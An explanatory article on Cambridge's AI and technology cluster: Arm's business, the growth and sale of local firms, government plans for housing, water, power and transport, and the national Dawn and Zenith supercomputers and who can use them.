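# AI in Cambridgeshire: the Silicon Fen cluster, its supercomputers and its safety research

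## What is Silicon Fen, and what AI work is done there?

Silicon Fen is the cluster of technology firms and laboratories in and around Cambridge, a university city in the east of England about 50 miles north of London. It is named after the Fens, the flat, drained marshland that begins just north of the city. Cambridge is the county town of Cambridgeshire. Peterborough, a larger city about 30 miles to the north-west, has its own council. In 2017 the government created the Cambridgeshire and Peterborough Combined Authority to cover both cities and the area between them. Its elected mayor, Paul Bristow, has powers over matters such as transport, skills and economic growth.

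Artificial intelligence is one of several industries in the cluster, alongside drug development, genetics and electronics. The city also has Zenith, a publicly funded AI supercomputer launched in June 2026, and two university centres that study the risks and social effects of AI.

### How the cluster formed and renews itself

People in Cambridge date the growth of local technology firms from the 1960s. In 1970 Trinity, one of the University's richest colleges, founded the Cambridge Science Park on the northern edge of the city, where young firms could rent space close to the laboratories their founders had come from. The home-computer maker Acorn, one of the best-known local start-ups, dates from 1978. Acorn designed its own processor in the 1980s, and in 1990 it set up Arm with Apple and the American chip company VLSI to sell that design. Hermann Hauser, who co-founded Acorn, later co-founded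 the venture capital firm Amadeus Capital Partners and backed other people's companies.

Many firms begin as spin-outs, companies that academics form to sell something they developed at the University. Cambridge Enterprise, the University's commercialisation office, pays for patents and early trials and takes shares in some of the resulting firms. It spent £3.2 million on patents and trials in 2024–25, according to the University of Cambridge, and the firms in its portfolio have raised £4.9 billion in later funding since 1995. Other firms' only link to the University is that their founders studied there. Staff and alumni of its computer science department alone have started 370 firms.

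Growing firms then tend to move a few miles rather than leave the area. According to Cambridge Ahead, a group of local employers, business parks and similar sites hold 77% of the jobs in the area's knowledge-intensive companies, up from 67% a decade ago. These companies work in information technology, life science, high-tech manufacturing and specialist services. Cambridge had 281 equity deals between 2020 and 2024, more than anywhere in the UK except London. *Cambridge Cluster companies build global status* (Quested, 2025) reports that cluster firms raised $2.086 billion in venture capital in 2025, of which $1.189 billion went to technology and the rest to life science.

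### How large it is

Estimates of Silicon Fen's size vary because people draw its boundary in different places. Most of the figures come from a database of company accounts kept by the University of Cambridge's Centre for Business Research. Cambridge Ahead's *Cambridge Economic Overview 2026* (2026) covers Greater Cambridge, which is the city and the surrounding district of South Cambridgeshire. The University's figures cover the "city region", which is everything within 20 miles of the centre. The firm count for the city region comes from an earlier edition of the University's figures, *Cambridge innovation in numbers*.

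| Area | What is counted | Number | Jobs | Yearly turnover | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater Cambridge | Knowledge-intensive firms and research institutes | 2,500 | about 90,000 | £21bn | Cambridge Ahead |
| City region | Knowledge-intensive firms only | over 4,700 (earlier edition) | 72,500 | £25bn | University of Cambridge, University of Cambridge |

The smaller area appears to have more jobs because its total includes research institutes. The Cambridge Judge Business School reports that universities and non-commercial institutes employ another 39,000 people across the city region. According to its notes on method, the school counts worldwide turnover, so the Cambridge total includes sales abroad by firms such as Arm. The school also counts a company as "based" in Cambridge only if its main address is there. Microsoft, Apple and Amazon are classed only as "active" in the area,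 so the headline numbers exclude some of the best-known AI employers.

There is also no separate count of AI firms. The nearest category is information technology and telecoms. The Centre for Business Research's *Analysis of Business Location Changes* (2026) lists 2,495 companies in that category across the whole Combined Authority area in 2023–24. They had 24,103 staff, about three in ten of all knowledge-intensive company jobs, though most of those people presumably do not work on AI.

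The cluster is small but very productive by world standards. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency, ranks innovation clusters by their patents, scientific papers and venture capital deals. WIPO's *Cambridge, United Kingdom* (2026) places Cambridge, with an estimated population of 499,014, 71st in the world by size and second by intensity, meaning output per head. Only the area around San Jose and San Francisco ranks higher on intensity. Arm files the most international patent applications in the cluster, slightly more than the University.

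The Centre for Business Research (2025) found that knowledge-intensive jobs in Greater Cambridge grew by 6.2% a year between 2018 and 2024. In 2024–25 they fell by 2.3%, the first annual fall since Cambridge Ahead's figures began in 2011–12. Life science and advanced manufacturing account for most of the drop. Technology firms cut their staff by only 0.9%, and their turnover rose by 14.8%.

### Arm

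Arm still has its headquarters in Cambridge, and for most of its history it has sold no chips. Its engineers design processor cores and the instruction set, the list of basic commands that a processor can carry out. A customer pays a licence fee to use a design, designs its own chip around it and has a manufacturer make the chip. The customer then pays Arm a royalty on each chip shipped. Arm therefore receives the licence fee well before the royalties, which can continue for many years if the design is popular.

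Arm took in $1.44 billion in the three months to September 2026, 27% more than a year earlier. Hsiao (2026) reported in *Arm's quarterly revenue rises 27% as licensing outpaces smartphone-weighed royalties* that most of the increase came from licences. Licences and other income brought in $773 million, up 50%, and royalties $670 million, up 8%, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Arm第二财季营收14.43亿美元增27%，GAAP净利润降45%* (2026). Arm's customers reported shipping more than ten billion chips for the quarter, so the average royalty was less than seven cents per chip. A few large contracts can swing the licence figure, so one quarter isn't enough to show a lasting change. In the previous quarter, Arm (2026) earned more from royalties ($715 million) than from licences ($574 million).

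Arm's main owner is SoftBank, a Japanese investment group that bought the company for £24 billion in 2016. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, agreed to buy Arm from SoftBank in 2020 but gave up in 2022 after regulators objected. SoftBank listed Arm on the Nasdaq in New York in 2023 and kept about 90% of the shares.

For AI, Arm mainly sells designs for CPUs, the general-purpose processors that work beside GPUs in data centres. GPUs do the many simultaneous calculations that a model needs, while the CPU sends them data and runs the ordinary software around the model. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all make server CPUs from Arm designs, and Nvidia uses them in its own systems. According to Arm, its designs were in 15% of the servers at the largest cloud companies in 2024 and more than half in 2025. The company also sells designs for AI in phones and robots. *Arm unleashes new agentic AI designs*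 (Takahashi, 2026) describes the new designs that Arm announced for all these markets in September 2026.

Arm's newer venture is a finished chip, the "AGI CPU", which it launched in March 2026 as its first data-centre processor of its own. The initials usually stand for artificial general intelligence, but here they are only a brand name. Wang (2026), in *Arm readies AGI CPU shipments, eyes 3Q stream in fiscal 2028*, reported in July that shipments would begin by the end of 2026 and that chip sales would eventually become a third revenue line in Arm's accounts, alongside licences and royalties. By November, according to 凤凰网, Arm expected the first commercial deliveries between January and March 2027 and sales of up to $2 billion over two financial years. Selling chips carries a risk that licensing did not. Arm keeps about 97% of its revenue after direct costs because it manufactures almost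 nothing, and it will keep a much smaller share of what it earns from physical chips. It will also compete with some of the companies that pay for its designs.

### Microsoft and Google DeepMind

Microsoft opened its Cambridge research laboratory in 1997, its first outside the United States. Much of the work there has little to do with chatbots. In 2025 its researchers described in the journal *Nature* an analogue optical computer, a machine that does arithmetic with light. The brightness of tiny lamps represents one set of numbers, a filter dims each beam to represent a second set, and sensors add up the light that gets through. This performs the multiplication and addition that make up most of the computation in running an AI model. Electronics then adjust the signal and send it through again, repeating the process until the signal settles on an answer. The aim is to use less energy, though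 the machine they built was far too small to run a large language model.

Another Cambridge team published a model called Muse in *Nature* the same year. The team trained it on recordings of people playing a video game made by Ninja Theory, a Microsoft-owned studio in Cambridge. Given a short stretch of play, the model generates a plausible continuation, including both the images on the screen and the player's button presses. The team intended it as a tool for trying out game ideas, but a model that predicts the consequences of actions is also of interest outside games.

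Google DeepMind is based in London. Its clearest tie to Cambridge is a professorship of machine learning in the University's computer science department, funded by a 2018 gift from DeepMind. Neil Lawrence, who had previously worked for Amazon in Cambridge, became the first holder in 2019. The University, not DeepMind, employs the professor. Google has also funded research at the University's Centre for Human-Inspired AI, and DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis studied computer science at Cambridge.

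DeepMind's known links to Cambridge are gifts, research funding and former students, which do not amount to a laboratory in the city. Cambridge Ahead's *Cambridge bucks national gloom as Government growth mission takes root* (2026) lists Nvidia, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft as the American technology giants on Station Road, the street of offices beside the railway station, but does not list Google. The list covers only one street, so it cannot rule out an office elsewhere.

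### From laboratory to sale

Several AI companies began in Cambridge and grew large. Darktrace, founded in 2013, makes security software that learns what activity is normal on an organisation's network and raises an alarm when it detects something unusual. Wayve, which two Cambridge researchers started in 2017, trains a neural network to drive using camera images and examples of driving instead of hand-written rules and detailed maps. It moved to London while still small.

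Featurespace is an example of a company that began in a research group and later came under foreign ownership. Bill Fitzgerald, a professor in the University's engineering department, worked on statistical methods for finding unusual events in streams of data. He and his student David Excell founded the company in 2008 to apply these methods to fraud. Fraud systems at the time usually blocked payments that broke a fixed rule, such as a limit on spending abroad. Featurespace built a model of each customer's habits and updated it with every transaction, so a purchase that looked ordinary for one customer could look suspicious for another. Banks and payment companies bought the software.

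In 2020–21 the company moved from West Cambridge, where the University has many of its science buildings, to the Cambridge Science Park. Visa bought it in December 2024. A sale like this can also remove a firm from the local figures. When a company stops reporting its own staff numbers, usually because it has been bought, the Centre for Business Research excludes it from its analysis for every year, including those when it was independent.

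### Do firms leave before they grow large?

Local employers often complain that Cambridge firms go to foreign buyers or to London before they have grown large. Sam Hyde, who runs the Cambridge technology company TTP, told Cambridge Ahead that British capital for growing firms had not kept pace with their needs.

The Centre for Business Research found that 671 knowledge-intensive companies left the Combined Authority area between 2015 and 2024. Only 162 of them went to London, and 210 stayed in the East of England. They employed 2,719 people in total when they left, or about four each. Information technology did worst, with arriving companies bringing 396 jobs and departing companies taking 1,643, equal to about 8% of the sector's average employment over the period.

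But the Centre counts a firm's staff on the day it moves, so its figures leave out later growth, which is what the complaint is about. A start-up of five people that leaves for London and later employs a thousand goes into this table as a loss of five. Wayve, for example, raised more than $1 billion in a funding round led by SoftBank in 2024, years after it had left. The low headcount therefore fits the complaint fairly well, since firms that leave before they grow will be small when they go.

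The evidence on foreign sales is stronger, although the best figures cover the whole country. CIIP, an industrial policy group at the University of Cambridge, found that foreign companies bought about 60% of the spin-outs from the UK's top 15 universities that were acquired between 2012 and 2021. Since 2012, 80% of British spin-outs that floated on a stock exchange have done so overseas. The University lists 27 companies with Cambridge origins that have reached a value of $1 billion, and at least ten of them have come under foreign ownership, including Arm, Darktrace and the software company Autonomy. These firms had already grown large by then, so it is debatable whether they were sold too early.

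Some firms do grow without leaving. The ScaleUp Institute, which promotes fast-growing companies, says the Cambridge database identified 296 of them, with a combined turnover of £5 billion. That averages about £17 million each, which is typical of a medium-sized business and far less than Arm's turnover.

Defenders of the sales reply that the money and the people come back, and Autonomy is their best example. Hewlett-Packard bought the company in 2011 for about $11 billion. Autonomy's founder, Mike Lynch, put some of the proceeds into an investment firm that became Darktrace's first backer, and several Autonomy managers went to work at Darktrace. Darktrace floated in London in 2021, and the American investment firm Thoma Bravo bought it in 2024 for about $5.3 billion. Buyers sometimes stay and invest too. The American company Illumina, which bought the Cambridge gene-sequencing firm Solexa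 in 2007, now has its European headquarters just outside the city and runs a programme there that gives genetics start-ups seed money and laboratory space.

These are good examples, but nobody has used them to calculate an overall rate of return, and the cluster's investors do not put all their money back into Cambridge. Cambridge Ahead finds that they invested at least £110 million in 490 firms outside the Oxford–Cambridge corridor between 2016 and 2025. The fall in the number of new companies is a bigger problem for the defenders, since one would expect that number to hold up if company sales were steadily leading to start-ups. Greater Cambridge gained an average of 1,129 new companies a year between 2013 and 2019, then 812 a year between 2019 and 2025, and only 620 in 2024–25. Those totals include businesses of every kind, and high costs or a weak national economy may explain much of the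 fall. However, the Cambridge Judge Business School also finds a decline among knowledge-intensive firms, which it considers especially worrying because new firms of that kind go on to add jobs quickly.

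## How do national and local government plan to expand the cluster, and what limits it?

High costs may be one reason fewer companies are starting in Cambridge, and the national government hopes to reduce them by building. It wants more housing, transport links and science-based business in the Oxford–Cambridge corridor, which covers the two cities and the land between them. Ministers in London control most of the money, while local bodies run the broadband programme and decide most planning applications.

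### The corridor

In 2017 the National Infrastructure Commission, which advises ministers on large projects, proposed up to a million new homes in the corridor between Oxford and Cambridge by 2050, along with a railway and a fast road. Ministers adopted the idea as the "Oxford–Cambridge Arc". They cancelled the road in 2021 because its costs outweighed its benefits. In 2022 they also gave up on a single plan for the whole area, because the Conservative government had turned its attention to poorer regions, but they kept the railway.

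Rachel Reeves, then Labour's Chancellor, revived the corridor in January 2025. The Treasury announced that it could add as much as £78 billion to the UK economy by 2035, a figure it attributed to industry experts. This is a best case that depends on the homes, transport and private investment all arriving. It is unclear whether the sum is yearly or cumulative. If it is cumulative, it would average less than £8 billion a year over ten years, about a quarter of one percent of national output.

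New building may not be enough to expand the cluster. *Scaling the OxCam corridor* (Airey, 2026) reports a comparison with leading clusters abroad by Public First, a research consultancy, and the Oxford-Cambridge Supercluster Board. They ranked the corridor second last, ahead of only Tel Aviv, on the conditions that let companies grow. The corridor had five venture capital rounds above $100 million in 2025, while Austin in Texas had 22. The Board exists to promote the region, so it has an interest in stressing problems that ministers could fix. But houses and a railway would not by themselves end a shortage of late-stage capital.

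The East West Rail line is meant to link Oxford and Cambridge through Milton Keynes and Bedford. Engineers have finished the western part. The government set aside £2.5 billion for the project in 2025, but the stretch from Bedford to Cambridge still needs planning consent and new track across open country. Trains are unlikely to run the whole way before the 2030s.

By autumn 2026 the government had confirmed that it would go ahead with the corridor. Hutchins (2026) welcomed this in *The government must go further for Cambridge Science Park*, but argued that the planning system should move as fast as the companies it serves.

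### The development corporation

Ministers have created the Greater Cambridge Development Corporation to manage growth around Cambridge. A development corporation can buy land, compulsorily if the owner refuses to sell, and put in the roads and pipes that a large site needs. The Cambridge Growth Company handled the preparatory work. According to *Greater Cambridge Development Corporation publishes interim board membership*, a post on the local blog Cambridge Town Owl (2026), the Conservative minister Michael Gove set up the company and Labour kept it.

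Parliament approved the Greater Cambridge Development Corporation in July 2026. The housing ministry, MHCLG, expects it to last at least 25 years and then return its assets and powers to local institutions. According to MHCLG's *Greater Cambridge Development Corporation* (2026), the corporation has powers over land and infrastructure from the start, but needs a second order from Parliament before it can take over any planning decisions. Even then, the existing councils' planning service would normally decide applications for fewer than 1,000 homes. At its meeting on 2 December 2026, the corporation's board was still due to decide how to set up its planning work (Greater Cambridge Development Corporation, 2026).

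The government has announced £800 million for development around Cambridge and Oxford, £400 million in October 2025 and £400 million in 2026. John Healey, who was Chancellor by October 2026, added money for the Cambridge Development Corporation to test a new way of financing land, housing and infrastructure. The pilot will receive £95 million in 2027–28 and £10 million the following year (Cambridge Town Owl, 2026, *Cambridge Development Corporation to run pilot for financing model*). The government is also negotiating with the Combined Authority over a zone in which local government would keep some of the tax on business property from 2028, but they have not yet agreed the terms.

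Most residents who replied to the government's consultation did not want the corporation, while most companies did. MHCLG received 773 replies between February and April 2026, including these:

| Who replied | Replies | Opposed or mostly opposed | Supportive, some with conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 617 | 68% | 21% |
| Councils and neighbourhood planning bodies | 40 | 48% | 38% |
| Companies and professional bodies | 52 | 8% | 81% |
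| Interest groups and voluntary organisations | 36 | 42% | 39% |

People chose whether to reply, so the responses may not represent opinion across the area. About three-quarters of the opponents raised local democracy, fearing that a body answering to ministers would take decisions away from elected councillors. MHCLG replied that the mayor and council leaders would sit on the board and that councils would still decide the vast majority of planning applications. It also promised a review within two years. The board has since agreed to hold four public meetings a year, though in December it kept its papers on business planning and the planning set-up confidential.

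Other opponents argued that Cambridge lacks money and water, and that a new organisation would supply neither. Cambridge City Council's *Initial response to government's Development Corporation for Greater Cambridge* (2026) makes a similar point. The council's leaders have asked for years for national investment in water, sewage, electricity and transport, which local planners do not control. The government answered that the corporation could combine public grants with private investment and could later borrow. This only partly answers the objection, because MHCLG also confirmed that the corporation will not take over the duties of the water and power companies.

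Meanwhile, the councils are still planning for growth. In August and September 2026 they held the last consultation on a new Local Plan, which sets out where homes and workplaces may go. On 18 November, councillors were also due to consider a large application for denser building at the Cambridge Science Park. *Greater Cambridge Development Corporation’s Statement of Intent* (Cambridge Town Owl, 2026) reports that council officials recommended approval, but claims the scheme would ruin the skyline. Ministers have yet to decide the boundaries of the council that will replace the present ones.

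### What the Combined Authority can do about AI

The Combined Authority has no power to regulate AI or license models, and it does not decide who may use the national supercomputers. It can pay for training, transport, business support and trials of new technology. In one local trial, AI-controlled traffic signals cut pedestrians' waiting time by up to 30% when the system gave them priority. Public bodies in the area have also tested self-driving shuttles and buses.

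Mayor Bristow, who wants the area to become the fastest-growing local economy in the UK outside London, launched a Local Growth Plan shortly before Christmas 2025. The Cambridgeshire and Peterborough Combined Authority's *Plan to boost broadband speeds and mobile coverage gets backing* describes better broadband and mobile coverage as central to the growth plan. The authority has more influence over this part of the digital economy than any other.

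### Broadband and mobile coverage

Connecting Cambridgeshire, a programme hosted by the county council, carries out this work. The Combined Authority has funded and led it since 2017. Telecoms companies build most of the network, and the programme's staff help them get permits, find sites and apply for subsidies. The number of companies installing full fibre, which is glass cable all the way into the building, rose from five to 14 under the programme's 2021–25 strategy.

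A successor strategy runs to 2029, and the Combined Authority's board approved funding for it on 28 January 2026. Its main target is for gigabit broadband, which can download 1,000 megabits a second and usually uses full fibre. It was available to 85% of homes and businesses in 2024, a year ahead of the national target, and to 92% by January 2026. Connecting Cambridgeshire's *Cambridgeshire and Peterborough Digital Connectivity Strategy 2025* aims for 99% before 2030. The target in the board's funding decision is slightly lower, at "over 98%".

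The last few percent of premises will be the hardest to connect. Much of the area, including the Fens, is farmland with scattered houses, and a company may have to dig a long trench to reach a handful of customers. The national scheme Project Gigabit is therefore spending £69 million to connect about 45,000 hard-to-reach premises, or roughly £1,500 each. Its contractor, CityFibre, began work in January 2024 and was due to finish by 2027. Jackson (2026) reported in *Norfolk County Council Issues Update After CityFibre Scale-Back Fibre Broadband Build* that CityFibre has since scaled back its building in neighbouring Norfolk. Cambridgeshire depends on the same company, though the change in Norfolk does not show that work in Cambridgeshire will be delayed.

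Connecting Cambridgeshire expects some premises to miss out and suggests satellite or mobile broadband for them. It has also found a significant number of gaps in towns, so the divide is not only between Cambridge and the countryside.

Mobile coverage is further behind. In a 2023 survey, 5G reached between 1.3% and 68% of the area, depending on the network. The strategy adopts the national aim of "standalone" 5G in all populated places by 2030. Standalone networks use only 5G equipment, whereas most early 5G relied partly on 4G equipment. The board also wants a 10% improvement in 4G. Connecting Cambridgeshire's surveys found places where the signal was worse than the operators' models predicted, with gaps even in the small city of Ely. Operators are reluctant to pay for new masts where their models show adequate coverage.

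Better broadband does not give Cambridge more computing power for AI, because broadband only carries data and GPUs do the calculations. When someone in a Fenland village uses a chatbot, the line carries a short message to a data centre, possibly in another country, and brings back the answer. A slow connection is often good enough for that. Training a large model requires thousands of GPUs working together, usually in one place, over links hundreds of times faster than a gigabit line. The GPUs also need a great deal of electricity and cooling.

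Local employers have begun to treat data centres as a separate problem. On 2 December 2026, Andrew McGowan of Cambridge Ahead published a piece on the infrastructure data centres would need. Cambridge Town Owl (2026) replied the same day, in *Cambridge Ahead needs to talk about governance issues on infrastructure*, that the group had published little about how local government would have to change to manage that infrastructure.

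### Water

Cambridge gets most of its drinking water from the chalk beneath the surrounding countryside, which also feeds rare, clear streams. Heavy pumping lowers the streams. Pressure on the water and sewage systems has delayed planned development since 2022, according to MHCLG's *Addressing water scarcity and wastewater capacity in Greater Cambridge* (2026). The area had another drought in 2026. CambsNews reports that the wider region could be short of 800 million litres a day by 2050, about a third of what it uses now.

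The long-term remedy is to bring in water from elsewhere. The earlier government paper *Addressing water scarcity in Greater Cambridge* described a pipeline from Grafham, a reservoir in the west of the county, that would supply 26 million litres a day until 2036. A new Fens Reservoir would then provide 43 million. Until the pipeline opens, growth depends largely on saving water. The government is paying to fit water-saving devices in social housing and public buildings, including £5 million for council buildings, to offset the water needs of new development.

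Since April 2025, Cambridge Water, the local supplier, may also restrict any new business connection that needs more than 20 cubic metres of water a day, about what 130 people use at home. This limit matters for laboratories and data centres, and a data centre that cools its machines by evaporating water could easily exceed it. The company reported in its *WRMP24 annual review 2024-25 joint regulator letter supporting information response* that it had refused nobody under this rule. Only one proposed development had exceeded the limit, and its developer changed the design to use less water.

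Environmental campaigners doubt that the savings will be large enough. Cam Valley Forum's *Addressing Cambridge water scarcity* (2024) criticises the company's claim that it can persuade households to use 30% less water per person. The Forum, which campaigns for the local river, suspected that the company was measuring the cut from unusually high use during the pandemic, and that much of the reduction would have happened anyway. It also noted that the company admitted taking 31% more water than its licence allowed at its Abington site in 2022–23. Ministers reply that the area can grow while its streams are protected. But their December 2026 report still listed demonstrating the savings as a task to be done, which suggests that the Forum's doubts remain reasonable.

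### Housing

In the mid-2020s a typical home in Cambridge cost about ten times a typical local salary, compared with a little under eight times across England. Organisations told MHCLG that this makes it hard to attract and keep staff, and that some companies had placed work abroad as a result.

The councils want to allow more building, and their draft Local Plan includes about 48,000 homes by 2045. Cambourne, a new town west of the city, may gain up to 13,000 homes, for a total of about 19,500. Councils in the area already approve homes faster than the national average, and many residents object less to the number of homes than to building them before local services are in place. They cited Northstowe and Waterbeach, two large new settlements, as places where houses were approved well before schools and doctors arrived. The government accepts this criticism and wants the corporation to put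 infrastructure first.

### Electricity

New laboratories, electric cars and heat pumps all add to demand on the local grid, and a large data centre would add more. The Greater Cambridge Partnership, a group of councils and the University that spends a government grant for transport and growth, estimated in the early 2020s that the grid would need about three times its capacity by 2031. It proposed two new substations to step down high-voltage power for local use.

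The companies that own the electricity network, not the councils, decide when to build most of this equipment. The new corporation can help by telling them early where growth will go and by making its own sites more efficient, but it cannot require them to provide a connection. Electricity got much less attention than water in the 2026 consultation, where only some organisations raised it as an "emerging concern". It would matter more if Cambridge tried to attract large AI data centres.

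### Transport

People who cannot afford to live in Cambridge commute into it, often by car on crowded roads. Transport was the most common complaint about infrastructure in the consultation, and respondents blamed repeated changes of plan. The Combined Authority's latest transport strategy is the fourth in just over 12 years, according to *Final Greater Cambridge Transport Strategy published* (Cambridge Town Owl, 2026).

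In September 2026 the government approved a busway from Cambourne to Cambridge, with a 2,000-space park-and-ride site. The decision followed four consultations and an eight-week public inquiry. Many objectors wanted a different route, but the Greater Cambridge Partnership's chair, Brian Milnes, said almost all of them agreed on the need for better public transport (*Cambourne to Cambridge route approved*, 2026). The county council expects to appoint contractors in early 2027, and they must complete the detailed design before the main construction begins.

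A larger transport system, probably light rail, is only a proposal. The corporation was preparing the first formal case for it in December 2026. The corporation has no transport powers and must work with the Combined Authority and the county council. A new law obliges both authorities to cooperate, and if they do not, ministers can transfer their transport powers to the corporation.

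## What do Cambridge's supercomputers provide, and who can use them?

The University of Cambridge runs two AI supercomputers, Dawn and Zenith, for researchers and small companies across the UK. Both are part of the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a national programme that provides free computing time on machines in Cambridge and Bristol. Applicants request time from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funding agency.

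### Why a university hosts national machines

A supercomputer is a large group of servers joined by a network fast enough for them to share one calculation. It needs a suitable building and staff who can keep it running and help scientists adapt their programs. Cambridge already had both. The University of Cambridge had built GPU machines in 2013, 2017 and 2021. Its computing service also works for other British researchers and selected companies, according to the university's *Research Computing Services*.

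This experience saved time. Intel reported that Dawn went from concept to its first speed test in less than six months. The much larger Isambard-AI in Bristol, which needed a new building, took almost two years, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*.

Ministers announced Dawn in November 2023, during the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Data Center Dynamics' *Breaking Dawn* describes it as part of a £300 million plan for AIRR. The plan followed a government review of computing that the Cambridge service had contributed to. The service's director, Paul Calleja, said the review was always going to recommend much higher spending.

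### From Dawn to Zenith

Dawn has 1,024 Intel GPUs in 256 Dell servers. It opened to a few early users in January 2024 and to the whole country in July 2025, when AIRR began. When new, it was the UK's fastest AI supercomputer and the 41st fastest computer of any kind in the world. By November 2026 it had fallen to 117th.

In January 2026 the government announced £36 million for more computing power at Cambridge. Varsity's *Gov grants £36m to Cambridge supercomputer* reports that £16 million came from the science department, DSIT, and £20 million from UKRI. The result was a separate machine, Zenith, which Dell built with AMD's MI355X GPUs, though the announcement had presented the money largely as an upgrade to Dawn. Part of Zenith's funding comes from a second programme, the National Compute Resource, so AIRR projects probably do not get all of its time.

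The University launched Zenith on 10 June 2026, but in August the machine was still in early access and closed to ordinary projects. By late November the University of Cambridge's *Zenith Quick Start Guide* described it as a "newly launched service", open to projects with an allocation from outside the University. PyTorch, the most common software for building AI models, has a standard tool for starting large jobs, but on Zenith it still worked only within a single server. Users needed another way to start jobs that spanned several servers.

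Dawn still appears to be running. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told Parliament in April that all 1,024 of its chips were in operation, and the November guide to Zenith still lists Dawn as a current University service. But the UK government's *AI Research Resource* now lists only Isambard-AI and Zenith as available, so new applicants may not be given access to Dawn.

### Is Zenith six times as powerful?

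In *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful* (2026), the UK government promised a sixfold increase in AIRR capacity at Cambridge but did not say how it had measured the increase. Published speeds suggest a much smaller gain.

TOP500 ranks supercomputers twice a year by how fast they solve an enormous set of simultaneous equations. Zenith scored 34.77 petaflops in June 2026, about 1.8 times Dawn's score of 19.46 (one petaflop is a million billion calculations a second). This may overstate Zenith's advantage, because Dawn might have scored higher with more tuning. Dawn has the higher theoretical top speed on the test, at 53.85 petaflops against 46.16, but it reached only 36% of that speed, while Zenith reached 75% of its own. The Cambridge team ran Dawn's test within three weeks of receiving the servers, and its listed score was the same two years later.

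The test uses 64-bit numbers, which are accurate to about 16 decimal digits. Physical simulations often need that accuracy because small errors build up. AI models work well with much less precise numbers, usually 16 bits or fewer, and a chip can do many more calculations with them in the same time. insideHPC's *£225M HPE-NVIDIA ‘Isambard-AI’ Supercomputer Launched in UK* (2025) gives Dawn and Isambard-AI a combined 23 "AI exaflops", or 23,000 petaflops. Their combined score on the 64-bit test is 236 petaflops.

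AMD's chip is about one and a half times as fast as Intel's at 64 bits and three times as fast at 16 bits, because AMD designed more of it for AI. But Zenith's core count in the TOP500 list implies that it has 576 GPUs, a little over half as many as Dawn. Based on the makers' advertised speeds and the number of chips, Zenith is about 1.7 times as fast as Dawn at 16 bits. The similarity to the 1.8 ratio from the 64-bit test is a coincidence, since that result depends on how far Dawn fell short of its theoretical speed.

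| Machine | GPUs | 64-bit test score (petaflops) | Advertised 16-bit speed (petaflops) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dawn | 1,024 Intel | 19.46 | about 860 |
| Zenith | 576 AMD (implied) | 34.77 | about 1,450 |
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 Nvidia | 216.5 | about 5,400 |

Dawn and Zenith together, which the promise about total capacity would allow counting, have less than three times Dawn's capacity. One way to get a sixfold increase is to compare a single AMD chip with a single Intel chip, each in its fastest mode. But AMD's fastest mode uses less precise numbers than Intel's, and the comparison ignores how many chips each machine has. It is not known whether the government calculated the figure this way.

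Isambard-AI is far larger than either Cambridge machine. It is about six times as fast as Zenith on the 64-bit test and nearly four times as fast at 16 bits. It cost about six times as much, at £225 million.

Each of Zenith's GPUs has 288 gigabytes of memory, against 128 on Dawn. A language model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers set during training, takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. It fits on one Zenith GPU but has to be split between two on Dawn. Zenith is also easier to use, because PyTorch code written for Nvidia's chips generally runs on it unchanged.

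### Who can apply

AIRR time is free, but the work must take place in the UK and aim to benefit the country. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, last updated in June 2026, lists three access routes as available, although one had closed in January. UKRI awards the time in GPU-hours (one GPU used for one hour).

| Route | Who it is for | Largest award | GPUs kept busy | Status in November 2026 |
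|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Researchers in universities, companies and other organisations, including first-time users | 10,000 GPU-hours over 3 months | 4.6 | Open |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized organisations developing AI products | 20,000 GPU-hours over 3 months | 9 | Open |
| Innovator | Larger research teams and partnerships | 150,000 GPU-hours over 6 months | 34 | Closed 16 January 2026 |

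According to the University of Cambridge's *Dawn*, approved projects are assigned to Cambridge or the other site, depending on which is suitable and available. The assignment matters because usage limits are set in hours, regardless of the chip. At 16-bit precision, a Zenith GPU can do about three times as much in an hour as a Dawn GPU.

The government also gives start-ups computing time through Sovereign AI, its venture fund, and has occasionally invited proposals for particular kinds of research. UKRI says it will add more routes for large projects. Until then, a university team that needs more computing time than the Gateway route offers has no regular way to apply for it.

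### What an award is enough for

A Gateway award of 10,000 GPU-hours is enough to run about 4.6 GPUs continuously for three months. The University of Cambridge's *Running jobs on DAWN* sets a provisional limit of 64 GPUs per user, and a user running that many would use up the award in six and a half days. Each job can run for at most 36 hours, so a longer training run has to save its progress and resume in a new job.

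That is enough, for example, to adapt an existing open model to medical records, train a specialist model on satellite images, or run experiments on how a language model works inside. If a Zenith GPU achieved 40% of its advertised speed, a full Gateway award would amount to about 3.6 × 10²² calculations. OpenAI used roughly nine times as many to train GPT-3 in 2020. The largest Innovator award would have been more than enough to train GPT-3.

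Leading AI companies now work on a much larger scale. Olson (2026) reports in *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?* that Anthropic has access to more than 220,000 Nvidia chips through a single agreement, about 380 times the number of GPUs in Zenith. No AIRR award is large enough to build a competitor to Anthropic's best models. A start-up also could not use Rapid Access to run a finished chatbot for paying customers, since the route covers only development before a product goes on sale.

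### What users have achieved

In November 2026 the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST), which is now responsible for AIRR, published an evaluation by the consultancy London Economics. It covers the setup and first months of Dawn and Isambard-AI, and draws partly on a user survey. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that 43 universities were responsible for 414 projects. About two-fifths of all users said that AIRR had led to new innovations, products or services. The vast majority thought the benefits outweighed the trouble of getting access.

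These answers are encouraging, but they come from people who received something valuable for free and may want more of it. They also don't show how much of the work would have happened anyway. A May 2026 survey of Isambard-AI's users addressed that question more directly, and 87% said they were doing work that would have been impossible without free access. Isambard-AI had more than four-fifths of the GPUs that London Economics studied, so the results provide little evidence about Dawn alone and none about Zenith.

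AIRR had enough capacity to meet demand during the evaluation period, but London Economics saw signs that limited capacity was starting to hold users back, especially as Sovereign AI gave out more computing time. Isambard-AI already runs at over 90% of capacity. Cambridge, Oxford and the three biggest research universities in London accounted for 82% of early use, according to Varsity.

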